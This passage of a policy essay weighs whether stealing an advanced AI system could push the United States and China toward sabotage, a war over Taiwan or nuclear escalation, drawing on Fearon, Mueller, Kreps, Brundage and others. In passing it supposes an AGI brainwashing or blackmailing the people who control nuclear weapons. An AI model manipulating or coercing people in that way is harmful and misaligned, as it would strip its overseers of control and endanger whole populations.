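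Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely. A strike and a defence that together stopped 99 per cent of 300 warheads would still let three through, and each could destroy much of a city. The other side could also get around the defence with missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones released near ports, or small bombs smuggled into the country in advance, as large quantities of drugs already are. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

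He concludes that governments have less reason to race or attack to stop a rival from getting AGI first. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological weapons. He admits he has no good answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, though he thinks this ability would create even bigger problems.

### Whether AI could find the weapons

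Other analysts think AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. To find them, it would have to combine satellite images, undersea sensor data and intercepted messages quickly enough to follow every weapon as it moved. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously than Fearon does. They compare people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a capability that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

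Their reply is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon is vulnerable. The main obstacles Fearon describes would also apply to a superintelligence. It could not predict a coin toss it had no information about, and it would need factories to make its sensors and missiles. The attacker's new weapons and the defender's new submarines would both take time to build, so the defender would not necessarily fall behind.

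Fearon's case is weaker on hacking, because hacking needs no new factories and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. He says only that he would be surprised if there were no way to secure communications with nuclear forces. He thinks an attack on command systems would disable them only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government. But a state that has just stolen an AI that can do research could look for software flaws within weeks, while its victim might need years to rebuild its command systems.

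Fearon also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more effective without making it reliable. He doubts that a leader would plan an attack on that basis, and sees more danger in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike. Steps that countries take to protect their weapons could add to that danger. For example, a bomb hidden near an enemy's port to deter an attack would be hard to destroy, but its discovery could start a war.

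### When a false belief is enough

Mueller accepts that leaders often misjudge the strategic situation. He writes that an AI race would cause a war only if leaders wanted to use force and then decided that it was a good idea despite the risks. Both steps depend on what they believe. If Chinese generals told their president that American AI would be able to track every Chinese submarine by next spring, the president might consider attacking this winter, even if the generals were as wrong as American analysts had been about Soviet missiles. The collection's editors also conclude that fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

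Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a desperate country starting a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. But wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years, even though hostility has been common, and he expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be. He thinks small or secret attacks are harder to deter and could escalate.

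Anyone advising a government faces a dilemma. Clark notes that officials who understand how powerful AI may become could be more willing to attack, but officials who know nothing about it would be unprepared. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival already feels insecure. He adds that the American government has little control over such claims, because companies and individuals attract investment by making the largest ones they can.

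*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the prospect of a decisive advantage gives rivals a reason to attack. If Fearon is right, that advantage doesn't exist, and the United States would be taking enormous risks to pursue it. One objection is that a country might race for something smaller, such as faster growth or better conventional weapons, which would be worth having and would not threaten anyone's survival. But its rival would have to believe that it wanted nothing more.

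Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer not to race if it could be sure that the other wasn't racing either. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. If they are right, a theft does damage beyond the loss of the lead, because it makes the victim much less willing to trust the thief's promises of restraint.

### Ambiguity and speed

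Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about a faster race, but both would see dangers in this case. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of similar uncertainty. Once AGI exists, governments might use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and avoid some misunderstandings.

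Her proposal depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency, in which rivals can see test results and the scale of training. A theft would probably destroy that transparency, because the victim would publish less and the thief would hide that it had the system. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify a war, but after a theft a government might have to decide without anything better.

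Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His prediction is much closer than Kreps's estimate to what forecasters expected in late 2026. He observes that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways of talking to each other. With AI, a government might think it had weeks or months before its nuclear deterrent stopped working, and the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming.

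Kreps's argument and Brundage's can both be true in this case. The victim would have too little information and time, and waiting for better information would give the thief longer to use what it had stolen. If the victim believed, as Fearon does, that its nuclear weapons would still work next year, it could safely wait.

### Sabotage, conventional war and nuclear use

Covert sabotage is the most plausible use of force after a theft because it is cheap and deniable, and might delay the thief without killing anyone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. If the model includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, conditions for cooperation can arise. The model has two players and fixed payoffs, so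 it leaves out accidents and divided governments, but its result is consistent with Mueller's point that cheap attacks are hard to deter.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would go further. It might be impossible to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. But states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have fought preventive wars before, and the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

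A theft weakens one of the reasons to doubt that a nuclear-armed state would fight over an AI lead. A data centre running a stolen AI researcher would not look harmless to the country that built the system. But other governments would see an ordinary data centre, and the thief would claim the model as its own. The victim might have to reveal how its spies knew otherwise, or attack without much support from its allies.

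Nuclear weapons could even make a limited conventional war seem safer. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* traces this idea to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely. Leaders who are confident that nobody wants a nuclear war may take more risks short of one. A president who fully accepted Fearon's argument might therefore be less afraid of a disarming strike and more willing to bomb a data centre.

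A deliberate nuclear attack to recover an AI lead would make little sense, because on almost any estimate the harm from retaliation would far outweigh the value of the lead. If AI theft led to nuclear use, it would more likely happen through a conventional war that leaders were losing or no longer understood. Such a war could most easily begin in Taiwan.

### Taiwan and its chip factories

A country that has stolen an AI that can do research needs chips more than anything else, so a theft could make Taiwan's chip factories more important to China. Capturing them would not help China much at first. They depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on foreign materials, parts and expertise, which a war would cut off, and the fighting might destroy the factories. Stopping their production might help China more. Existing American data centres would keep running, but their owners would lose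 most of their supply of new chips, while Huawei could keep making its own in China. A Chinese leader with a stolen AI researcher and few chips could see this as a way to stop the United States from regaining its lead. It would still be a terrible gamble, because China's economy also depends on Taiwanese chips and on trade that the war would stop.

American leaders might expect China to attack Taiwan once China's AI had improved. That would give them a reason to send forces early, which China could take as preparation for Taiwan's independence or for an American attack. The dispute about stolen software would then have become a dispute about Taiwan, which both governments had already considered fighting over.

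Fearon thinks AGI would not help a country conquer a nuclear power, but he allows that it could help one seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent cares about less than its own survival. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. But on the whole he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance, and an army crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed.

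Once a war over Taiwan had begun, strikes on data centres would be a smaller step than in peacetime. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its economy, even if AI had not caused the war.

### From a conventional war to a nuclear one

The United States and China each use some systems for both conventional and nuclear war. The satellites that warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, so China would gain from disabling them in a conventional war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American forces trying to protect their bases might destroy nuclear weapons without meaning to. Attacks on the headquarters and communications that control those missiles would carry the same risk.

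The side under attack could not easily tell what the attacker intended. If, as Fearon says, hacking could disable command systems only temporarily, an attacker planning a disarming strike would have to launch it soon after the systems failed. Leaders who lost contact with their forces would know this, and might have only minutes to decide whether the enemy was trying to win a battle near Taiwan or was about to destroy their nuclear weapons. If they also believed that the enemy's AI could find their mobile launchers, they would have more reason to expect a disarming strike.

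The 2018 American policy left open a nuclear response to cyberattacks and to other non-nuclear attacks on the country's nuclear command and warning systems. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but a Chinese leader who thought the United States was gradually destroying China's nuclear arsenal might not feel bound by that promise.

AI could further shorten the time for decisions. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other before people can step in. The name comes from the 2010 stock market crash, when prices collapsed within minutes. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, since the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for launching its missiles, and a weaker country losing ground might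 want one too. Automating only conventional forces would not remove the danger, because those forces could attack command systems that nuclear forces also use.

Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing the conventional battle can still raise its bid, so the result depends partly on which country cares more. A theft of AI secrets could make a conflict over Taiwan more dangerous by putting the future of AI at stake as well. Each government might think it had more at stake than the other and expect the other to give way first.
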